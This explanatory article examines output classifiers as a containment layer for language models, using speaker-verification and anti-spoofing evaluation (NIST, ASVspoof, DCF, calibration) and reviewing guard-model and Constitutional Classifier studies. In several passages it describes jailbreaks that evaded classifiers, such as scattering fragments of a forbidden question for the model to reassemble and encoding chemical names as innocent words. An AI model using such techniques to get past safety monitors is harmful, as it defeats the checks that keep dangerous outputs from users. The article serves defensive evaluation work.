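# How reliable are output classifiers as a containment layer for generative models?

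## What is an output classifier, and what can speaker verification teach about it?

A generative model produces new text, sound or images after training on very large amounts of existing material. The best known are large language models, which answer a user's request by generating one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Some of what these models can produce is dangerous, such as detailed help with a chemical or biological weapon, so developers train them to refuse requests for it. Users can sometimes get around this training with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or arranging a request so that the model complies. Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, some developers add safeguards that do not depend on the model's own behaviour. One is the output classifier, a separate detector that scores what the model generates and can block or flag it.

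The purpose of an output classifier is containment, which means keeping harmful outputs from reaching the person who asked for them. A developer who relies on one for this accepts that the model may comply with a dangerous request, and counts on the classifier to catch the answer. The classifier has to work against people who are trying to get past it, and it has to let through the far larger number of ordinary answers that merely resemble harmful ones. AI companies have only a few years of measurements on how well classifiers do this. Speech researchers have a much longer record, first in speaker verification (deciding from a recording whether the speaker is the person they claim to be) and then in detecting forged voices.

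### Where a detector can stand

Where a detector sits determines what it can read and what it can still prevent. At the earliest point, it reads only the request and can block it before the model generates anything. This is not an output classifier, but it is often used alongside one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that pairs a classifier on the request with another on the answer. However, a request can hide its purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor to that system, reports that attackers got past the request classifier by scattering fragments of a forbidden question through harmless material and having the model reassemble it.

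A classifier that reads only the answer scores it regardless of how the request looked. It usually scores the text while the model is still generating it, because users expect to see words as they appear, and it can stop the model mid-answer. This means it must judge unfinished text, and an opening paragraph may be harmless by itself but become part of something harmful when the next one is added. The classifier also lacks the context needed to understand some answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe answers in which the model, on the attacker's instruction, had replaced the names of chemicals with innocent words. Someone who knew the request could decode such an answer, but a classifier that read only the answer had little evidence that it was harmful.

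An exchange classifier closes part of that gap by evaluating the answer together with the request that led to it. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, one classifier scores the request, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as it is generated, each time using the whole conversation so far. This takes more computation than running a small detector on the answer alone, which is one reason developers look for signals that require less. The signal that requires the least comes from a probe, a small classifier that uses the generating model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces each token, instead of its text. A simple probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation.

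When an exchange scores high, a detector can block it or escalate it. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a cascade, a first classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier, which decides. The first classifier can be oversensitive, because its false alarms use some extra computing time but don't block the user's answer.

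Finally, a company can run detectors over stored conversations. This review isn't urgent, so the company can use its slowest and best models, bring in human reviewers, and look at everything an account has asked over several weeks. It can then close the account or repair a classifier that let a harmful answer through, but the user already has that answer. The review may deter misuse and limit repeated misuse, but it is not containment in the sense defined above.

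All of these positions depend on the user reaching the model through the defender's computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a private copy without the classifier.

### Speaker verification as the same decision

Speaker verification systems guard things like telephone banking. A customer first records a sample of their voice, and when a caller later claims to be that customer, the system compares the two recordings. *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* (Gonzalez-Rodriguez, 2014) calls each comparison a trial. In a target trial the caller is the claimed speaker, and in a non-target trial the caller is someone else. The system returns a score, higher when the two recordings are more likely to come from one person, and accepts the caller if the score exceeds a threshold. In practice the scores of target and non-target trials overlap, so no threshold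 separates them without error. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts (an impostor gets in) but increases false rejects (the real customer is turned away), and lowering it does the opposite.

A speaker verification system measures how closely a voice resembles the enrolled speaker's, so a good forgery can fool it. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Khan, Malik et al., 2022) surveys the ways of producing one: playing back a recording of the victim, synthesising the victim's voice from text, converting the attacker's speech into the victim's voice, or adding small distortions to the audio that push an automatic system towards the wrong decision. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado et al., 2019) describes a test of a verification system that was strong for its time. Against ordinary impostors, its equal error rate (the error rate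 at the threshold where the false accept and false reject rates are equal) was slightly above 2%. When the test included synthetic and converted voices, it rose to 36% for male speakers and almost 40% for female speakers.

The remedy was a second detector beside the first. Speech researchers call it a countermeasure, and its only job is to separate genuine recordings from forged ones. In the classical form that Sahidullah and colleagues describe, the designer builds one statistical model of natural speech and another of forged speech, then asks which of them better explains the acoustic measurements *X* taken from a new recording:

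score(*X*) = log *p*(*X* | natural) − log *p*(*X* | forged)

A positive score means that the measurements fit the model of natural speech better. The system accepts the recording if the score reaches a threshold that the designer fixed beforehand using separate development data. Current countermeasures compute the score with a neural network, but they still compare it with a threshold in the same way.

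An output classifier decides whether an output is harmless or harmful, much as a countermeasure in speaker verification decides whether speech is natural or forged. Each backs up a defense that can be fooled, either the model's refusals or the verification system. Both reduce a complicated object to one number, need a threshold chosen in advance, and face an opponent who wants a false accept. Classifiers on language models usually run the scale the other way, with high scores for harm, but this doesn't affect the comparison. The two fields overlap in at least one product, GPT-4o, where OpenAI added a speaker-matching classifier to stop the model from speaking in any voice but the approved ones.

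### Three decades of shared tests

The most useful lesson from speaker verification may be its practice of testing different teams' systems on the same data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held its first speaker recognition evaluation in 1996, with 10 systems and 4,000 trials. Greenberg (2024), in *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*, counts about 20 evaluations since then, with recent ones typically involving hundreds of systems and millions of trials. The procedure has stayed broadly similar. Under the plan for the 2024 evaluation (NIST, 2024), NIST sends every team the same recordings without the answers. The teams, who are not allowed to listen to the recordings, process them on their own machines and return the results for NIST to score.

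Gonzalez-Rodriguez describes how NIST designed each round to break what had worked in the one before. NIST moved from landlines to mobile phones, then to eight microphones recording the same call, then to bilingual speakers who enrolled in one language and were tested in another. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 round used Tunisian Arabic, French and English, and drew 11 teams from 26 sites. That round was still the latest in the series when *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed its results.

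The impostors in a standard non-target trial are other people who make no effort to sound like the target, so a system can do well against them and still accept a competent forgery. Research on forgery existed, but Sahidullah and colleagues recall that most early groups tested their countermeasures on in-house recordings with a handful of attacks, so nobody could compare results or tell whether a countermeasure would work on a new attack. University and industry researchers have run the ASVspoof challenges since 2015 to address this. The first edition used ten methods of synthesis and conversion, five of which appeared only in the final test. The 2017 edition covered replayed recordings. The 2019 edition covered synthesised, converted and replayed speech, and involved six organising institutes and 19 data contributors (*ASVspoof 2019*, 2021). In *ASVspoof 2021*, Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues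 (2021) added a task on deepfake speech and, for the first time, gave participants no training data matched to the test, reasoning that a real defender cannot know what the next forgery will be like.

The fifth edition, ASVspoof 5, ran as a challenge in 2024, and Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) published the full results for 53 teams in *ASVspoof 5* in January 2026. The challenge's recordings come from almost 2,000 volunteers reading audiobooks on their own equipment, while earlier editions used about 100 speakers in studio conditions. An earlier paper, also titled *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), explains how the organisers made the forgeries. They divided the source speakers into three groups. One set of contributors built speech synthesisers from the first group's recordings, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on the resulting fakes. A second set of contributors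 built forging tools from the second group's recordings, adjusted them after testing their fakes on the stand-in detectors, and then cloned voices from the third group for the development and test data. The test contains 16 attacks, none of which appears in the training or development data. Seven of them carry an added distortion designed to mislead the countermeasure, the verification system or both. The organisers also passed some of the genuine and forged test material through telephone and internet compression. Teams could enter a countermeasure alone or a complete verification system that resists forgery. In the closed condition they could train countermeasures only on the supplied data, while the open condition also allowed large pre-trained speech models.

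### Where the comparison breaks down

The ASVspoof organisers know which voice recordings are forged because they made the forgeries, so each label records a fact about where the sound came from. No comparable fact settles whether an answer about toxic chemistry is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore have language models write a list of criteria for each test question and count how many of them an answer satisfies. They class an answer as harmful if it scores at least half as high as the answer of a model without safeguards. This rule is workable, but the threshold is a choice, and a stricter or looser one would change the number of recorded failures without any change in the classifier. The score also measures how detailed an answer is, not whether a reader could do anything with the information.

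The definition of forged speech is also slightly unclear. Wang and colleagues report that some ASVspoof 5 participants questioned it, because compression based on neural networks leaves marks on genuine speech much like those that voice synthesis leaves on fakes. Sahidullah and colleagues point out that a gifted human mimic produces entirely natural speech, with no traces of synthesis or playback for a countermeasure to find. An output classifier cannot rely on such traces, because everything a language model generates is synthetic, whether harmless or dangerous. It has to judge what the text means. Error rates from speech therefore do not carry over to language models, but the methods of measuring them do.

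The two attackers also differ in what they control. A voice forger has his own generator, so he can produce a thousand versions in private, test them on a stand-in detector and submit only the best, which is roughly what the ASVspoof 5 contributors did on the organisers' behalf. The countermeasure has only the recording to work with. Someone misusing a hosted language model has to steer a model controlled by the defender, who can train it to refuse, place a probe inside it, read the request and record every failed attempt. The speech results therefore look too pessimistic as a guide to output classifiers. They look too optimistic in another respect, because a forged voice must still pass for one particular person, which limits how far the forger can alter it, whereas an answer can take any form that its reader knows how to decode. Cunningham and colleagues found that such disguises tend to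 make the model's answers worse, but by such varying amounts that nobody can say in general how much quality the misuser loses.

The last difference is who can check the results. After the early ASVspoof challenges, the organisers released the recordings and answer keys, so outsiders could rerun the whole test. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's staff designed the tests, set the questions and reported the results on their own company's classifiers. Some secrecy is reasonable here, because publishing a labelled collection of successful answers about weapons would release the harmful output that the classifier is meant to contain.

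The speech field is also less open than a quick comparison suggests. NIST forbids participants to compare themselves publicly with named rivals without the rivals' consent, and it leaves names off its summary charts. Shared data leaks into training. The ASVspoof 5 organisers had to bar speech models pre-trained on one popular public collection because it included speakers from the test. In 2024, NIST announced an invitation-only pilot, the *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation (SRSE) 2024* (2024). In a sequestered evaluation, the evaluator keeps the test data to itself.

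## How is a threshold chosen between two kinds of error?

Moving a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The invented scores below show the rate of this trade-off for a detector of forged speech. It scored ten genuine recordings and ten forgeries, giving higher scores to speech that seemed more natural.

| Recordings | Scores |
|---|---|
| Genuine | −1.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4, 1.9, 2.5, 3.1, 3.8, 4.6 |
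| Forged | −4.9, −4.0, −3.3, −2.6, −2.1, −1.2, −0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 1.6 |

Suppose the countermeasure accepts every recording that scores at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Forgeries accepted (false accepts) | Genuine recordings rejected (false rejects) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| −0.6 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

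A threshold of −2 admits every genuine caller and half the forgeries. Raising it to 2 stops every forgery but also locks out six of the ten genuine callers. The trade-off changes as the threshold rises. Moving from −2 to −0.6 stops two forgeries and locks out one genuine caller, while moving from 0 to 1 stops one more forgery and locks out two more genuine callers.

A detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the two error rates against each other for every possible threshold, usually on axes stretched to make small rates readable. Changing the threshold only moves the operating point along the curve, so lowering both error rates at once requires a better detector. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the point where the two rates match. In this example it is 20%, at a threshold of 0.

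### Why speaker verification gave up the equal error rate

The EER is convenient for comparing detectors because it reduces a whole curve to one number and nobody has to say how bad either error is. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020) note in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* that speaker verification researchers nevertheless stopped using it as their main measure long ago, and that NIST has used a detection cost function in its evaluations since 1996. Anti-spoofing researchers kept the EER longer. The ASVspoof challenges of 2015 and 2017 ranked countermeasures by it. The 2019 challenge moved to a cost function for a countermeasure and a verification system in series, and ASVspoof 5 replaced the EER for standalone countermeasures.

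Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, finding the threshold where the two rates are equal requires knowing which recordings are forged, but a bank has to set its threshold before the calls come in. Second, the EER treats both errors as equally important, which they rarely are. They say the EER may still be good enough for a pilot study that tests only whether a detector can tell the two classes apart.

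Kinnunen and colleagues use the example of a bank to show why the number of errors must be considered along with the cost of each. If 99% of the people requesting access are the real account holders, the bank may lose more by turning customers away than by admitting the occasional fraudster, even though one fraud costs more than one rejected customer. The same detector could reasonably be set to different thresholds for a smart-home device and an online bank.

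### Putting a price on each error

The detection cost function (DCF) makes these prices explicit. Let C_miss be the cost of one false reject, C_fa the cost of one false accept, and *p* the share of forgeries among all recordings. At a given threshold, the average cost per recording is

cost = (1 − *p*) × C_miss × (false-reject rate) + *p* × C_fa × (false-accept rate)

The first term multiplies how often a genuine recording arrives by how often the detector rejects it and by what that costs. The second does the same for forgeries. Dividing everything by *p* × C_fa changes the units but not which threshold is cheapest, and gives the form that ASVspoof 5 used:

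DCF = β × (false-reject rate) + (false-accept rate), where β = C_miss(1 − *p*) / (C_fa *p*)

For the challenge, Wang and colleagues set C_miss at 1, C_fa at 10 and *p* at 0.05, which gives β = 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.90. The formula therefore weights the false-reject rate nearly twice as heavily as the false-accept rate, even though a single false accept carries ten times the penalty of a false reject. This is because the organisers assume 19 genuine recordings for every forged one, so a given false-reject rate produces 19 times as many errors as the same false-accept rate.

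In the example of twenty recordings, the EER threshold of 0 gives a DCF of 1.90 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.58. Lowering the threshold to −0.6 reduces the DCF to 1.90 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.49, and no other threshold gives a lower one. Raising a threshold lowers the DCF if the false-accept rate falls by more than β times the rise in the false-reject rate.

The formula also sets a minimum standard for a countermeasure. Accepting everything, which is the same as having no countermeasure, has a DCF of 1, and rejecting everything has a DCF of β, here 1.90. A countermeasure with a DCF of 1 or more is therefore no better than having none.

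The costs and the share of forgeries are assumptions about a future use. Kinnunen and colleagues call the share "subjective" and note that it usually differs from the share in the test recordings. In ASVspoof 5's main test of countermeasures, about 80% of the recordings are forged, while the cost function assumes 5%. This mismatch is legitimate because one error rate is measured only on genuine recordings and the other only on forged ones, and the formula then weights them for the intended use.

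### From costs to a threshold

The DCF can compare thresholds on labelled data, but a developer would rather calculate the right one in advance. This is possible if the score is a log-likelihood ratio, the same kind of comparison that the classical countermeasure makes. For a score *s*, let *f*(*s* | genuine) be how likely that score is for a genuine recording and *f*(*s* | forged) how likely it is for a forged one. Then

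log-likelihood ratio = log [ *f*(*s* | genuine) / *f*(*s* | forged) ]

A value of 0 means the evidence favours neither side. With natural logarithms, 2.3 means the score is ten times as likely for a genuine recording as for a forged one, and −2.3 means the reverse.

Brümmer and de Villiers (2013), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, derive the threshold by comparing the expected cost of each decision. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

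(1 − *p*) × *f*(*s* | genuine) × C_miss ≥ *p* × *f*(*s* | forged) × C_fa

If we move the likelihoods to one side and take logarithms, this becomes a rule to accept when the log-likelihood ratio is at least −log β, which is called the Bayes threshold. For ASVspoof 5, the threshold is −log 1.90, or about −0.64.

The Bayes threshold depends only on the costs of the two errors and the base rate, so two very different detectors can use the same threshold if both return calibrated log-likelihood ratios. A customer who assigns different costs to the errors can change the threshold without retraining the detector. NIST made log-likelihood ratios compulsory in its 2012 speaker evaluation and stopped asking for accept-or-reject decisions, because the evaluators could compute the decisions from the ratios.

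### A worked choice for an output classifier

The same arithmetic works for an output classifier, with harmless answers in place of genuine recordings and harmful answers in place of forgeries. Suppose 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the developer thinks letting it through is 10,000 times as bad as blocking one harmless answer. Then β = 0.99999 / (10,000 × 0.00001), or about 10. If the developer thinks it is 1,000,000 times as bad, β is about 0.1. Treating the twenty invented scores as log-likelihood ratios for answers, with high scores meaning harmless, gives the following results.

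| Cost of a false accept, counted in false rejects | β | Bayes threshold | Harmful answers passed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | −2.3 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | +2.3 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Both rows use the same classifier and the same answers. With the lower penalty for passing a harmful answer, the classifier blocks an answer only when the evidence for harm is better than ten to one. With the higher penalty, it blocks an answer unless the evidence for harmlessness is at least ten to one, so it also blocks anything ambiguous.

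Over 100,000 answers, blocking everything produces 99,999 false rejects, while passing everything produces one false accept. The two cases differ so much because that false accept is as bad as 10,000 false rejects in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second. A developer who held the second view and had no classifier would do better to switch the model off than to run it.

When the risk is help with a weapon, nobody knows how much harm a false accept would do to within a factor of 100. A bank can look up its fraud losses, but an AI developer has to guess at the harm from a rare catastrophe. The calculation still relies on that guess, but it shows how much depends on it. A better classifier reduces that dependence because fewer answers fall between the two thresholds.

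In 2010, speaker verification went through a threshold change as large as the difference between the two rows of the table above. Brümmer and de Villiers combine the base rate and the costs into one number, the effective prior, which is the base rate that would give the same threshold if both errors cost the same. NIST tested systems at an effective prior of about 0.092 from 1997 to 2008, then moved to 0.001 in 2010, which raised the threshold from about 2.3 to 6.9 on the scale of log-likelihood ratios. Teams at first did not know how to calibrate their systems for the new threshold, and NIST had underestimated how many trials it would need. Brümmer and de Villiers conclude that both calibrating and testing a system at such a threshold require very large sets of trials.

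### What calibration adds

The Bayes threshold works only if the scores are log-likelihood ratios, and a detector's raw scores usually aren't. Suppose a programmer adds 3 to each of the twenty invented scores. Their order stays the same, and so do the DET curve and the EER. But at the ASVspoof threshold of −0.64, the detector now accepts eight forgeries out of ten, and the DCF rises from 0.49 to 0.80.

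Evaluators therefore calculate the DCF in two ways. The minimum DCF uses the best threshold chosen after seeing the correct labels, while the actual DCF uses the Bayes threshold, fixed beforehand. The minimum measures how well the detector separates the classes (its discrimination), and the gap between the two measures how much poor calibration adds to the DCF. In the example with the added 3, the minimum is still 0.49 and the gap is 0.31.

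Calibration is usually much easier to repair than discrimination. A developer uses labelled recordings to fit a function that converts raw scores into log-likelihood ratios. Often the function just multiplies each score by one constant and adds another, with both constants learned by logistic regression. As long as the function preserves the order of the scores, the minimum DCF stays the same and the actual DCF can fall towards it.

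Brümmer and de Villiers also test whether calibration has failed outright by comparing a detector with a default system that returns a log-likelihood ratio of 0 for every recording. The default system's decisions depend only on the base rate and the loss assigned to each kind of error. If the detector has a higher loss than the default system at some operating point, the user would make better decisions there by ignoring the detector.

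A detector can pass that test at one operating point and fail it at another. For a summary over all of them, Brümmer and du Preez proposed the measure C_llr in *Application-Independent Evaluation of Speaker Detection* (2006):

C_llr = 1 / (2 log 2) × [ average of log(1 + e^(−*s*)) over genuine recordings + average of log(1 + e^*s*) over forged recordings ]

Here *s* is the log-likelihood ratio that the detector returns. The result is in bits, and lower is better: a perfect detector would score 0, and the default system scores 1. Confident mistakes raise the result sharply. A genuine recording with a ratio of −1 contributes about 1.9 bits to the average for genuine recordings, while one with a ratio of −10 contributes over 14. The twenty original scores give a C_llr of about 0.61 bits. Brümmer and du Preez show that C_llr is equivalent to an expected cost over a range of applications, and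 that it splits into a part due to discrimination and a part due to calibration.

### The ASVspoof 5 calibration study

ASVspoof 5 was the first challenge in its series to examine calibration. The organisers ranked countermeasures by minimum DCF and encouraged, but did not require, teams to submit log-likelihood ratios. These four entries come from the results Wang and colleagues published. Two are from the open condition, which allowed large pre-trained speech models, and two are from the closed condition, which did not.

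| Team and condition | EER | Minimum DCF | Actual DCF | C_llr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45, open | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| T27, open | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 |
| T32, closed | 8.61% | 0.244 | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| T24, closed | 10.43% | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.42 |

Team T45's system separated genuine from forged speech better than any other in the challenge, but at the preset threshold it accepted every recording, including the forgeries, because its scores all lay between 0 and 1 and the threshold was −0.64. T27 came third in the open condition by minimum detection cost function (DCF), which is calculated at each system's best threshold, but first by actual DCF, which is calculated at the preset one. T45 was not an isolated case, since 15 of the 34 open entries had an actual DCF of 1 or more, which is no better than accepting every recording.

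In their later analysis, Wang and colleagues varied the assumed share of forgeries from 0.001 to 0.999 and recalculated the cost at each resulting threshold. Over much of that range, T45 did no better than accepting everything or rejecting everything. T27 had a lower cost there, close to the lowest that any recalibration of its scores could have achieved.

T45's scores looked like probabilities, so the organisers converted each score *y* with the logit function, log(*y* / (1 − *y*)), which turns a probability into log odds. For a detector trained on equal numbers of both classes, the log odds equal the log-likelihood ratio. This conversion removed most of the excess cost. T27 had used logistic regression, a more general method that doesn't require the scores to be probabilities already.

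The poor calibration of T45's system reflects more on the ranking than on the system. The ranking ignored calibration, so the team had little reason to calibrate its scores, and the problem was trivial to fix. But a bank that chose the winner by EER or minimum DCF, installed it and set the threshold in the standard way would have had no protection, and neither metric would have revealed the problem.

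### Are guard models calibrated?

The nearest equivalent in the language-model field is research on guard models, which are language models trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. The score is usually the probability that the guard model assigns to the word "unsafe" as against "safe". Researchers mostly test these scores by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins by confidence, calculate the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. For example, a bin with an average confidence of 95% and 70% correct predictions has a gap of 25 percentage points.

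In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. Most were overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. The best average ECE was 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on answers, and the researchers consider anything above 10% poor. On requests that contained jailbreaks, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct), but its ECE was 34.9%. Like T45, it separated the classes well, but its scores were little help in choosing a threshold.

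Liu and colleagues also found that calibration depended on which model had written the answer. The expected calibration error of the original Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from a model called Solar. A developer who calibrates a classifier on one model's answers therefore can't assume that the threshold will suit another model. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the answer with a single space, which is harmless whatever the request was. Llama Guard 3 gave these empty answers an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe requests and 16.4% after unsafe ones. Its scores depended largely on the request, although its task was to classify the answer.

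Simple fixes helped less than the logit helped T45. Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's log odds by a constant fitted on labelled examples. They fitted the constant on one small dataset and applied it to all the others, as a developer without matching data would have to. When the models classified answers, this reduced the original Llama Guard's average ECE from 22.7% to 19.4%, but raised that of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

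Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, got better results with calibration data that matched the test data. Hu used six general-purpose language models to moderate about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested on the other half, where expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which shows how overconfident the models were. A temperature of 9 turns a nominal certainty of 99.99% (log odds of 9) into 73% (log odds of 1).

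Hu points out that temperature scaling did not change any of the models' decisions. The models flagged anything they scored as more likely harmful than not, which puts the threshold at log odds of zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero. At a threshold of 2.3 or −2.3, temperature scaling would change some decisions. Calibration therefore matters most to a developer who has chosen a threshold by weighing the harm from each kind of error.

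Hu also gives a cost formula, equivalent to the DCF but in different units, and finds that the moderator with the lowest cost depends on the share of harmful content and the cost of letting it through. The table below applies the study's error rates to the earlier worked example, with a base rate of 1 in 100,000. As before, β = 10 means that a false accept is 10,000 times as costly as a false reject, and β = 0.1 means that it is 1,000,000 times as costly.

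| Moderator | False rejects | False accepts | DCF at β = 10 | DCF at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Block everything | 100% | 0% | 10.00 | 0.100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 1.52 | 0.551 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 8.56 | 0.162 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 2.80 | 0.102 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 1.95 | 0.106 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.82 | 0.255 |

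Only GPT-4.1 mini beats the better of the two policies without a detector, and only in the first cost column. The other four models for which Hu gives both error rates fail in both columns. These results may understate how useful the models are as classifiers. Several of the benchmarks consist of deliberately awkward cases, so false rejects should be rarer on ordinary traffic. Hu also left every model at its default threshold, and some might do much better with a threshold chosen to suit the costs. Hu's finding that OLMo-2-7B is the best choice when harmful content is rare may likewise reflect its default threshold more than how well it separates the classes.

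*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) applies the speech approach directly to text with a guard model called LLaDA-Guard. The model estimates how well the text fits each of the labels "unsafe" and "safe", then subtracts one log-likelihood from the other. This is the classical countermeasure's score with the sign reversed. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard model. The comparison resembles that of T45 and T27. Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe items above safe ones slightly better across all thresholds, but LLaDA-Guard had the higher average F1 when both used a fixed threshold of 0.5.

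Lek and colleagues chose 0.5 as a representative value because the real share of harmful items is often unknown. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it implies a relative weight for the two errors. If the score is a log-likelihood ratio converted to a probability assuming equal shares of harmful and harmless items, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. When 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful, a developer who keeps that threshold is treating a false accept as 99,999 times as bad as a false reject, knowingly or not.

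Recalibration cannot fix scores that have collapsed onto the same value, because no transformation can separate them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that reasons in writing before its verdict with one that returns only a label. The label-only model had an ECE of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, apparently because its written reasoning had already determined the verdict. With false rejects limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful items. The logit could fix T45 because its scores still differed from one another.

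A correctly set threshold can also go wrong later. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that stay the same while the model underneath them is updated. In one case, the probe's behaviour at a preset 1% target shifted almost sixfold. A developer monitoring only the area under the curve, which measures separation over all thresholds, would have missed this shift because the area changed by only 0.003.

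ECE has its own weakness for containment because it depends on the share of harmful cases in the test. A probability that is accurate on a half-harmful benchmark is far too high for traffic in which harm is rare. A log-likelihood ratio does not include that share, so a developer can combine it with whatever base rate applies. None of these guard-model studies makes C_llr or an actual DCF at a realistic base rate its main result, though either would test more directly whether a preset threshold will work.

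### What safeguard reports disclose

Academic studies of guard models tend to publish enough for outsiders to judge performance beyond a single threshold. Hu released every model's decision on every item, with confidence scores where available. Those scores let anyone plot the trade-off between the two kinds of error and try other thresholds. Lek and colleagues report a measure over all thresholds alongside results at a threshold of 0.5.

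Anthropic's reports on its own classifiers focus more on single operating points. *Constitutional Classifiers* says that the developers recalibrated their thresholds to reduce false rejects, and reports the outcome as a 0.38% rise in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations. In the successor paper, Cunningham and colleagues summarise each system by one refusal rate on production traffic and one rate at which red-teamers, people trying to defeat the safeguard, found serious vulnerabilities. Their exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries and had a vulnerability rate of 0.00885, while the final production system refused 0.050% and had a vulnerability rate of 0.00505.

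The production system was more robust and needed far less computing power, but it also refused slightly more. With results at only one threshold per system, a reader can't tell how much of the extra robustness comes from a better detector and how much from a stricter threshold. Two DET curves on the same test set would show this. The curves would contain no harmful text, so they wouldn't need to be kept secret like the test questions.

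## How do the classifiers on current language models work, and how did they do under test?

Anthropic's output classifiers are the best documented of those on commercial language models. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, describes the first generation, from January 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the second, from January 2026. Both generations target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both papers focus on defending against universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that get past the safeguards on most of the forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues reason that making such a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't check the answers, so a novice needs a method that works reliably on nearly every question.

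### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but real conversations about making weapons are rare, so Sharma and colleagues generated examples from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. Their sample rules on chemical weapons permit content on high-school chemistry and forbid content on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model with no safety training wrote requests for each category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translated and paraphrased this text, added known jailbreaks and harmless material from contractors, and had a model devise new jailbreaks. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewording generally improved performance.

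When a new threat appears or the classifier blocks too much, a developer can rewrite the rules and generate new data without waiting for real cases. Sharma and colleagues found that the rules about permitted content were essential for limiting false rejects.

The first generation had two classifiers, each fine-tuned from a Claude model. One checked the request. The other checked only the answer, updating its score after every token, and the system cut the answer off if the score passed the threshold.

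Training the second classifier was awkward because each label described a complete answer, while the classifier had to score unfinished ones. The researchers therefore trained it to predict, at every token, whether the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. Let *y* be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let *p*ₜ be the classifier's probability of harm after *t* tokens. Training minimises

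loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over all *t* of BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, a penalty of −log *p*ₜ if the answer is harmful and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) if it is harmless, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The first term, weighted by a constant λ, keeps the classifier good at predicting text, like the language model it came from, which helps prevent it from overfitting the labels.

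There was a further complication. The system can't take back a decision to stop an answer, so in use only the highest score matters, and any lower scores that come later make no difference. Sharma and colleagues brought the training into line with this by changing the definition of *p*ₜ as they went along:

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × (score at token *t*) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the highest score from the start can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token at a time.

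### Two first-generation systems under test

Sharma and colleagues first used the bug-bounty company HackerOne to pay people to attack a prototype. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Each red-teamer had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave, though nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. When the researchers required the full detail of an unguarded model and combined each person's reports, the best red-teamer had answers to six questions.

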